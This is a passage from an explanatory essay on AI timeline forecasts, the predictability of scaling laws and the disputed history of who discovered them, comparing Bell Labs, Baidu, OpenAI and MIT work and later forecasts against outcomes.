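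Yet Chinchilla had shown developers how to get a better model from the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. nostalgebraist explained why Cotra's forecast moved the other way. The forecast sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so it requires a model that uses enough compute to run, however good smaller models become. A forecast based on loss would have predicted transformative AI sooner.

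### Why the date looks too late

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson took the training requirement mostly from Cotra and added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do part of the research help produce better chips and algorithms. A central number in the model is the ratio between the compute needed to automate all cognitive work and the compute needed to automate the easiest 20%. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000. With the feedback loop, the median estimate for the time between those two levels of automation was about three years.

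Davidson's model put the median date for human-level AI at 2043, which a post on Astral Codex Ten describes as late by the standards of 2026. The post uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox to explain the error. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra compute, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, the product of a 3.6-fold increase in compute and a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms.

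GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations to train, so a requirement of 10^35 was 12 orders of magnitude away in 2020. Closing that gap takes 22 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to optimise for a fixed benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress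 had received less attention than any other part of the model.

The scaling exponent was a smaller problem, and correcting it moves the date in the opposite direction. OpenAI's laws could not have helped with algorithms, because they describe what happens when a developer trains larger versions of the same kind of network.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had distrusted the biological comparisons in Cotra's method and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that this has not happened so far, but credits Yudkowsky with being right that 2050 was too late. nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's model seemed complicated but depended on one or two doubtful numbers, such as the one for algorithmic progress. The size of the error supports that criticism. But the corrected date of 2030 is also a forecast, and its agreement with what other people now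 expect is weak evidence that it is right.

### From loss to abilities

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) made the case for scaling without calculating a date. Branwen wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, whose loss followed the trend of the smaller models. The scaling law OpenAI published that January gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute. The line OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 family gives 1.73, though on a different mix of text.

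Branwen had expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters. They did not, which Branwen took as a reason to build models with trillions. But GPT-3 had also learned to perform new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Branwen had not expected this from the usual test scores, and asks in the essay, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* uses scaling laws to predict when language models will reach roughly human-level performance, measured by how hard it would be to tell a model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this method with projections for investment, hardware and algorithms.

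The method relies on the fact that the part of the cross-entropy loss above the floor equals the average evidence, per token, that an ideal judge gains about whether a person or the model wrote the text. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. That takes 20 tokens if the model's loss is 0.23 nats above the floor, and 2,000 if it is 0.0023 nats above. The argument is that once a model can write passages as long as a scientific paper that nobody can distinguish from real ones, it could do the intellectual work of writing a paper.

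This gives an upper bound on the compute required, since a model may become very useful long before its writing fools an ideal judge. The bound is very sensitive to the floor, which is the least certain part of a scaling law. *Now this is forecasting* examines how the problems in DeepMind's published fit affect Epoch AI's forecast. For a text 100 times as long to pass the same test, the loss above the floor must fall by a factor of 100. DeepMind's original fit implies that this takes about 10^13 times as much compute, but the corrected fit implies about 10^11. Both formulas fit the measured runs reasonably well. At recent growth rates, though, a hundredfold difference in compute amounts to about two years if algorithms keep improving and almost four if they don't.

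### Four claims about scaling

People who call scaling predictable may be making any of four claims, which gained support at different times:

| Claim | First good evidence | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls smoothly as data grows | Bell Labs, 1993, for digits; Baidu, 2017, in four fields | Many confirmations, with known exceptions |
| Small runs reveal the slope | One Bell Labs forecast, 1993; the MIT group, 2019 | GPT-4, 2023 |
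| The same holds for parameters and compute | The MIT group, 2019, for parameters; OpenAI, 2020, for compute | GPT-3, 2020; GPT-4, 2023 |
| Lower loss brings particular abilities at foreseeable points | Almost none before 2020 | Mixed results |

A forecast of abilities needs all four, unless it can replace one of them with another assumption, as Cotra did with the brain.

### Learning curves that get worse

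More data can make a model worse, even when results are averaged over many training sets. Viering and Loog describe several examples in their review of learning curves.

In "peaking", now often called double descent, the error rises to a sharp maximum and then falls again as training examples are added. Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs and is trained on labels that contain random noise. With 100 examples, it has just enough weights to fit every label exactly, including the noise, but this can require very large weights that make its predictions on new inputs erratic. With fewer examples, many settings of the weights fit exactly, and the usual method picks one with small weights. With more examples, the noise averages out.

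The following errors are for independent, normally distributed inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a signal variance of 4. They exclude the noise in the test labels, which no model can predict:

| Training examples | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 10.4 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

A researcher with results for 50 and 90 examples would conclude that more data was harmful. Weight decay, if well tuned, removes the peak.

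Viering and Loog also describe "dipping", in which the error rises with more data and never recovers. A classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearer average can behave this way. Suppose all of class B lies at 10 on a line, while 80% of class A lies at 0 and 20% at 100. With one training example per class, the class A example is usually at 0, and the average error rate is 16%. With plenty of data, the average of the class A examples nears 20, so the classifier assigns every point at 0 to class B and its error rate approaches 40%.

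The classifier is unsuited to the task, and more data only makes its mistake more consistent. Developers of large models avoid most of these problems by tuning the models' settings and enlarging the network as the data grows. The exceptions still matter for forecasting, because a curve that is smooth over the measured range may not stay smooth beyond it.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The strongest public test of the claims about small runs and compute came in 2023, when OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 technical report that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers fitted a power law in compute, with a floor, to the small models' losses on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of its partial results, and reported that it was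 very accurate.

The 1993 Bell Labs forecast extended a learning curve by a factor of about five in data. OpenAI extended its law by a factor of 10,000 in compute, for a model that cost far more. OpenAI's forecast included a floor, unlike the formulas of January 2020, so it is better evidence for the general method than for those laws. OpenAI graphed the fit but did not publish the constants, the compute or the number of parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The forecast also covers only one successful run, and companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts.

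If every small run uses 20 tokens per parameter, data and model size always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects. Such runs can still predict a larger model with the same ratio, but they are a poor guide to a model with a very different ratio, such as Llama 3 8B.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve short programming problems from a set called HumanEval. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

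In another test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision after learning how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### Predicting particular abilities

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a test score when the test counts only complete answers. Suppose a correct answer requires 30 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete the answer about 4% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 21% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 74% of the time.

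GPT-3 showed the same pattern in arithmetic. OpenAI reported that the version with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time, while the version with 175 billion did so 80% of the time. Under the January 2020 law for parameters, the larger model's loss would be only about 18% lower. A forecaster could have used the law to predict that drop in loss, but not the improvement in addition.

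Scoring partial success can make such curves smoother, as OpenAI did by averaging the logarithm of the success rate across programming problems. This helps only if the smaller models occasionally succeed. Users still face a threshold because they need the whole program to work.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the loss predicts performance on a specific task. They reanalysed existing results for 46 tasks and found a predictable relationship in 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge. Small changes in the experiment could alter the result. For example, changing only the text used to measure the loss could change which training dataset appeared better.

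Forecasts of average performance have been more accurate. On 17 tasks where small models already did clearly better than guessing, researchers predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that took a twentieth of the compute. Irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average, and leaving out tasks that small models can't do removes many of the sudden jumps in ability that forecasters would most like to predict.

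Newer experiments predict accuracy directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. With models of up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests followed a power law in compute. The direct method also worked better than the two-step method, which combines the errors of two fits. Task performance can therefore be more predictable than the 39% suggests, at least for tests that researchers have already chosen and that smaller models can partly pass, but none of this work shows how to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

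### How recent forecasts did

If the link between scale and abilities were well understood, people forecasting in 2025 should have done well, since they had five more years of evidence than Cotra. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, included several personal forecasts:

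| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

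The evaluation group METR measures the task lengths by how long the work takes a person. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that solving problems with known answers was much easier than making new discoveries.

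Todd gives two main reasons for the misses, one of them arithmetic. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw the first rise and expected two more points per interval would predict 12% five intervals after the 2% score, but five doublings would take it to 64%.

Progress also sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's early forecasts often took a middle value between the old trend and the new one. Astral Codex Ten links the change to test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. OpenAI's 2020 laws relate loss to the compute used in training, so they could not have predicted gains from test-time compute or from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

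At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress, with AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was 75%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

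Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Even about a year ahead, experienced people who had access to the scaling laws could miss a benchmark score by 60 percentage points. But a handful of measures from one period can't establish that forecasters are always too cautious.

### What the early authors predicted

The early papers predicted error on tasks the models were already trained to do. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs predicted the error of one digit recogniser on a larger dataset. Banko and Brill expected more text to keep improving their systems' choice between confusable words, and recommended that the field invest in it. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu estimated the data and computation needed for much higher accuracy in speech, images and language. None of these predictions implied that a model trained only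 to predict text would write programs or follow instructions.

Kaplan and colleagues came closest to a general forecast, but their claim was modest. They expected larger language models to perform better and to learn from fewer examples. They called for research into whether a lower loss leads to better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement could hide major changes in ability. They compared this to an economy, whose steady overall growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

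Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws for data and compute to conflict at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 230,000 petaflop/s-days, which is above the top of that range. Using the original compute law in 2020 to predict GPT-4 would have gone against Kaplan and colleagues' advice.

A reader of the 2020 paper could reasonably have concluded that much larger training runs would keep lowering the loss, and that the models would probably become more useful. The paper's results did not settle whether anyone would pay for those runs. Cotra and Davidson got the growth in spending roughly right by studying budgets and chip prices. Branwen, who was more confident than most that scaling would work, thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race.

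## Who credited whom, and why the 2020 paper became the reference

The OpenAI researchers cited Baidu's learning curves, and the Baidu researchers cited the theory of the 1980s and 1990s. Neither group cited the 1993 paper in which Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs extrapolated the learning curve of a neural network.

### What the reference lists show

For theory, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu cite Haussler's 1988 bound, the work of Blumer and colleagues on the VC dimension, three papers by Amari and various co-authors, and several calculations from statistical physics. For experiments, they cite Banko and Brill's billion-word study, the *Deep Speech 2* paper and Google's study of 300 million images.

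They cite several works connected to the Bell Labs paper, but not the paper itself. These include the physics paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby that Cortes and colleagues had relied on, a later overview by Bell Labs co-author Vapnik, and a 1993 paper from the same conference series as the Bell Labs paper.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu omitted the Bell Labs paper, which would have been useful to them. They contrast the theorists' exponents with the much smaller ones they measured on real tasks, but the Bell Labs exponents show that real data can also produce values in the theorists' range, at least with small classifiers. The omission doesn't undermine their claim that, as far as they knew, they were the first to measure learning curves and model sizes across a broad range of applications, because the Bell Labs paper covered little beyond digits.

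Kaplan and colleagues cite 49 works and discuss the related ones after presenting their results. They credit Banko and Brill (2001) and Goodman (2001) with early findings of power laws relating performance to dataset size. This is generous, since Banko and Brill called their curves log-linear and Goodman was comparing methods. They describe the two Baidu papers, from 2017 and 2019, as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but note that Baidu found that dataset size must grow faster than model size, whereas their own results showed that it can grow more slowly.

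Only one of the 49 works that Kaplan and colleagues cite dates from the 1990s, a physics paper on correlations in literary English. They compare their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules, and hope that someone will find the "statistical mechanics" underlying them. They do not cite *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, which Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby published in 1992 and the Baidu researchers had cited. They also leave out *Deep Speech 2*, although Dario Amodei was its first author and a co-author of the OpenAI paper.

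The OpenAI researchers acknowledge earlier work on results that many people now credit to them alone. They see parallels between their rule for dividing compute and a 2019 paper by Aran Komatsuzaki, *One Epoch Is All You Need*. They also note that EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers from the same year, seem to follow an approximate power law between accuracy and model size.

The references in the OpenAI paper therefore lead to Baidu's paper, and through it to the theorists, but neither paper cites the 1993 paper from Bell Labs. *scClassify* and Viering and Loog, among others, do cite it.

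### How writers assigned the credit in 2025 and 2026

Recent research papers usually mention Baidu but disagree about how much it found. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives Baidu the most credit, dating the "modern era" of scaling laws from three works: the Baidu study, the OpenAI paper and the paper that introduced GPT-3. It describes all three as studies of language models, although Baidu's also covered images, speech and translation. It traces the earliest power laws to 1993, but credits a group of physicists, Barkai and colleagues, rather than Bell Labs.

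*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says early work such as the Baidu study had "already suggested" that performance scales predictably, but credits OpenAI with the first systematic observation of a power law linking a language model's performance to parameters, data and compute. That credit is defensible for the three quantities together. But Baidu's work on data was also systematic, because the researchers doubled the dataset step by step and searched for the best network at each size.

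D'Amico and colleagues cite Baidu, Google and the MIT group for power laws in data and network size, and call OpenAI's January 2020 paper "seminal". They also write that it showed loss falling as a power law down to an irreducible floor. But the paper's three main formulas have no such floor. That feature came from other work, so a researcher who relied on this description would credit it to the wrong paper.

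Writing for a wider audience often leaves out Baidu. Manning's textbook chapter credits the OpenAI paper with discovering that error declines as a power law. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, introduces Amodei as a co-author of "the original scaling laws paper". The textbook's claim is the less accurate of the two, because researchers had published the finding decades earlier. Willison's description is closer to a statement about the name "scaling laws", which the OpenAI paper did much to establish for the field.

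### People who moved from Baidu to OpenAI

No author of the Bell Labs paper worked on either of the later ones, but at least two people, and probably three, went from Baidu to OpenAI:

| Person | Link to Baidu | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Joined in November 2014; first author of *Deep Speech 2* | Joined in 2016 and left in December 2020; co-author of the January 2020 paper |
| Rewon Child | "R. Child" co-wrote a 2017 speech paper with Baidu researchers | Co-author of the January 2020 paper, for which he helped develop the transformer code |
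| Heewoo Jun | Co-author of the 2017 study | Co-author of the October 2020 study of images, video and mathematics |

Amodei's dates come from Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews. In a16z's *Improving AI*, Amodei lists the same sequence of employers and says he spent about a year at Google Brain between Baidu and OpenAI. The profile says he spent ten months at Google. Since he joined OpenAI in 2016, he must have left Baidu by about February of that year, nearly two years before the Baidu study came out.

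The evidence for Child is less direct. Two of the speech paper's other authors, Eric Battenberg and Adam Coates, had worked on *Deep Speech 2*, so R. Child was very probably their colleague at Baidu. The link is clear for Jun, because *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists him as an author of both the Baidu study and OpenAI's second scaling paper. But he could have joined OpenAI at any time between December 2017 and October 2020, so he may not have been there during the work for the January paper.

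The 2017 Baidu study and the January 2020 paper share no authors, but OpenAI knew of Baidu's results, because Kaplan and colleagues cite them. Amodei could also have brought to OpenAI the idea that speech recognisers improve smoothly with scale, and Child and Jun may have known how Baidu ran its experiments.

### The public argument over Baidu

In the interview with Nutanix in March 2024, Greg Diamos, a co-author of the Baidu study, said that its result led directly to work at OpenAI. According to him, Amodei had understood the implications better than most and "went on to put it into GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. Diamos dated the study to 2016, but it appeared in 2017. Amodei had by then been at OpenAI for at least a year, so he probably took the earlier work on speech with him, rather than the four-field study.

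Amodei gave his own account that November on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He recalls arriving at Baidu in late 2014 as a newcomer to AI and asking what would happen if the team gave its speech network more layers and more data. The models kept improving with more data, more parameters and longer training. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he adds, but he and his colleagues got an informal sense that scale helped. He first thought this might be true only of speech. The results of OpenAI's GPT-1 convinced him that language was the place to try scaling.

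Dario Amodei is too modest about the measurements. He told Big Technology that the speech work had a big impact on him because he "saw these very smooth trends". He may have had only an impression of them in late 2014, but *Deep Speech 2*, on which he was first author, gave error rates for five amounts of speech and several sizes of network when it came out in December 2015.

Amodei also said on the podcast that the paper he and his colleagues wrote in early 2020 "first showed it for language". That is true of compute but not of data, since Baidu and the MIT group had already measured power laws in data for language models. Amodei had begun his answer by saying that he could describe the history only from his own experience, and he named others who had come to similar views, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the computer scientist Rich Sutton and Gwern Branwen.

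The press then turned Amodei's recollection into a question of which country came first. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a reworded repost of a news report, describes a debate over whether Baidu laid the groundwork for large AI models before its American rival, and cites Amodei's memory of 2014 as evidence. The 2017 study is much better evidence, because it contains measurements that anyone can check. A contest between China and America also does not fit the facts well, since Baidu's laboratory was in Silicon Valley.

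Andrew Ng, who had led Baidu's AI research, made a milder claim in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter in a newsletter from the end of 2024. He wrote that his team at Baidu had shown performance improving along a straight line on logarithmic axes as a model grows, and called this "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws". "Precursor" is fair, but his description is slightly inaccurate, because the main lines in the Baidu study plot error against the amount of data rather than model size, with the best network chosen at each point.

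Ng traces his belief in scale to a diagram from his Stanford group that he presented in 2010. Adam Coates, who later worked on *Deep Speech 2*, had made the diagram with Honglak Lee. It showed accuracy rising with the number of features for a range of models. Ng says that this diagram, more than anything else, led him to start Google Brain to scale up deep learning. He recalls that Yoshua Bengio had advised him around 2008 to work on algorithms rather than scale.

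The 2010 diagram and Amodei's impressions from 2014 both support the claim that bigger is better. A scaling law is a stronger claim because it predicts how much better. Many people could have believed that bigger is better without evidence for a scaling law.

All three men have a stake in the story. Amodei runs Anthropic, a company whose strategy depends on scaling, and co-wrote the OpenAI paper. Ng's reputation rests partly on having backed scale early. Diamos co-wrote the Baidu study and had co-founded an AI company, Lamini, by the time of the interview. They were also recalling events from years earlier. Amodei has named different turning points, GPT-1 on the podcast and GPT-2 in the interview with a16z, though the interviewers did not ask quite the same question. The papers are better evidence of who measured what, and the interviews are mainly useful for showing how the idea spread.

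Posts on machine-learning sites later began to present the 1993 Bell Labs paper as a forerunner of scaling laws. In September 2025 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that deep learning was revealing something profound, as shown by results that held across many orders of magnitude and many decades. Blockchain.News explained his remark by referring to OpenAI's 2020 paper, although that paper was only five years old and Brockman had written of decades.

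### Four rival answers

Supporters of Bell Labs, Baidu and OpenAI can agree on every date and still disagree about who discovered neural scaling laws, because they disagree about what counts as the discovery.

Bell Labs has a claim to the credit because Cortes and colleagues had the essential method in 1993 and tested it on a real network. One could object that a single successful forecast for a digit recogniser shows a useful technique but doesn't establish a law. Theorists had also derived power-law learning curves before 1993, so Bell Labs was first only if credit depends on practical use on real networks.

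Baidu's supporters can answer the objection about generality by pointing out that Hestness and colleagues found the same power-law form in four fields. Hestness and colleagues also wrote that earlier experiments had not established whether power laws should hold across most of deep learning. If a law is a regularity that holds widely, they provided the first strong evidence for one. Baidu's case is weaker in that they did not test a forecast or give a law for compute.

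The case for OpenAI is that its law for compute and its rule for dividing a compute budget were different from earlier findings and more useful, because they addressed the decision that a laboratory with a lot of hardware has to make. The objection is that the rule was wrong. DeepMind's 2022 study replaced it, using a joint formula from the MIT group. A supporter can accept both points and still credit OpenAI with asking the right question and showing that loss falls smoothly over eight orders of magnitude in compute.

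Others see no single discoverer. Novikov places neural scaling laws in a tradition that goes back to Wright's aircraft factories. The timing supports a narrower version of this view. In 2019 and 2020, the MIT group and OpenAI independently reached similar formulas within months of each other, so someone would probably have found the result without OpenAI. But nobody could have used Wright's curve to choose between a larger model and more text, so treating every power law as the same discovery leaves out what the later researchers added.

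Part of the disagreement is over whether a discoverer is the first person to find something or the person everyone else learned it from. Neither Baidu nor OpenAI cited Bell Labs. That doesn't matter if being first is enough, but it seriously weakens the Bell Labs case if others must have learned from the discoverer. Baidu's claim is stronger by that second standard, because OpenAI did cite Baidu.

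### Why the credit went to OpenAI

A good explanation should cover both why Baidu's paper was neglected and why the MIT paper is less famous than either Baidu's or OpenAI's. The MIT paper appeared four months before OpenAI's and had a joint formula and tested forecasts.

Publication status does not explain who gets the credit. Baidu's study and OpenAI's both remained preprints, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) still cites them as preprints. The Bell Labs paper appeared in the proceedings of a leading conference but gets less credit than either.

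The name "scaling laws" probably helped by making OpenAI's paper easier to find for people already interested in the subject. A student who searches for the phrase will find that paper at once, but could easily miss one called *Learning Curves*. Hestness and colleagues put "scaling" in their title, but their abstract describes "learning curves" and "scaling relationships". The name can't have been enough, though, because Barkai and colleagues had called their 1993 paper *Scaling Laws in Learning of Classification Tasks*, and few people outside the theory of learning remember it.

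Language-model researchers overlooked the Bell Labs work because it had a different purpose. Cortes and colleagues wanted to save computing time, and later users of such curves wanted to plan sample sizes. None of them was asking what a much larger network could do. The same explanation doesn't work for Baidu, because Hestness and colleagues stressed "the importance of continued computational scaling", which is very close to OpenAI's purpose.

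The content of the OpenAI paper explains the credit better, because recent authors mention its new results on compute when they credit OpenAI. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* mentions compute and the allocation rule, and D'Amico and colleagues mention compute. OpenAI also kept the credit after the rule was corrected in 2022, a correction that *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* describes as a refinement. But new content can't explain why a textbook credits OpenAI with discovering that error falls as a power law, which is the oldest of these findings.

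Covering more fields seems to have done little to make a study the standard reference. Baidu's study covered four, but the standard reference is OpenAI's January 2020 paper, which covered only language. That paper is also better known than OpenAI's October 2020 study of images, video and mathematics.

GPT-3 could explain both the scholarly credit and the popular version. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, and several people worked on both, including Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Amodei. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its compute for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars. The model's abilities surprised people who had never read a paper on learning curves, and Branwen writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many had expected diminishing returns from such a large increase in size. Nobody had made a comparable demonstration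 for the Baidu or MIT results. The successful 1993 forecast for LeNet had impressed the network's designers, but a slightly better digit recogniser was unlikely to get much public attention.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* supports this explanation by listing the GPT-3 paper with the two scaling studies as a founding work. The GPT-3 paper mainly presented a very large model, so its inclusion suggests that people now count the demonstration as part of the discovery.

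The researchers' later careers probably reinforced the credit given to the OpenAI paper. Big Technology reports that turf battles and interference from China drove people away from Baidu's laboratory until it fell apart. Amodei and Kaplan helped found Anthropic. Interviewers now ask Amodei for the history of scaling because he runs a leading AI company, and he tells it from his own experience. This can help explain popular accounts from 2024 onward, but not why researchers took up the paper in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

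Forecasters may also have had some influence. But Cotra preferred OpenAI's results to Baidu's for technical reasons, so their influence looks more like a consequence of the paper's content than a separate cause.

The evidence that investors made the paper famous is weaker. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, told Big Technology that its founders could see a path to good models because they had "done scaling laws". But Eric Schmidt, one of the company's first investors, recalled having "essentially no data" and deciding based on the people. Amodei pitched Anthropic as having the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. Schmidt's recollection doesn't support that explanation of the paper's fame, though one investor's account can't settle the question.

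That leaves the compute results and GPT-3 as the two strongest explanations. They are hard to separate because both distinguish OpenAI from Bell Labs, Baidu and MIT, and both date from the first half of 2020. Yearly citation counts would not help, since the paper and the model came out in the same year. A better test would be to count citations of the OpenAI paper between 23 January and the end of May 2020 and check what each author cited it for. If researchers were already citing it much more often than the MIT paper, and mainly for compute, they had begun to credit it for its content before GPT-3. If the difference appeared only in the summer, GPT-3 probably made the paper famous.
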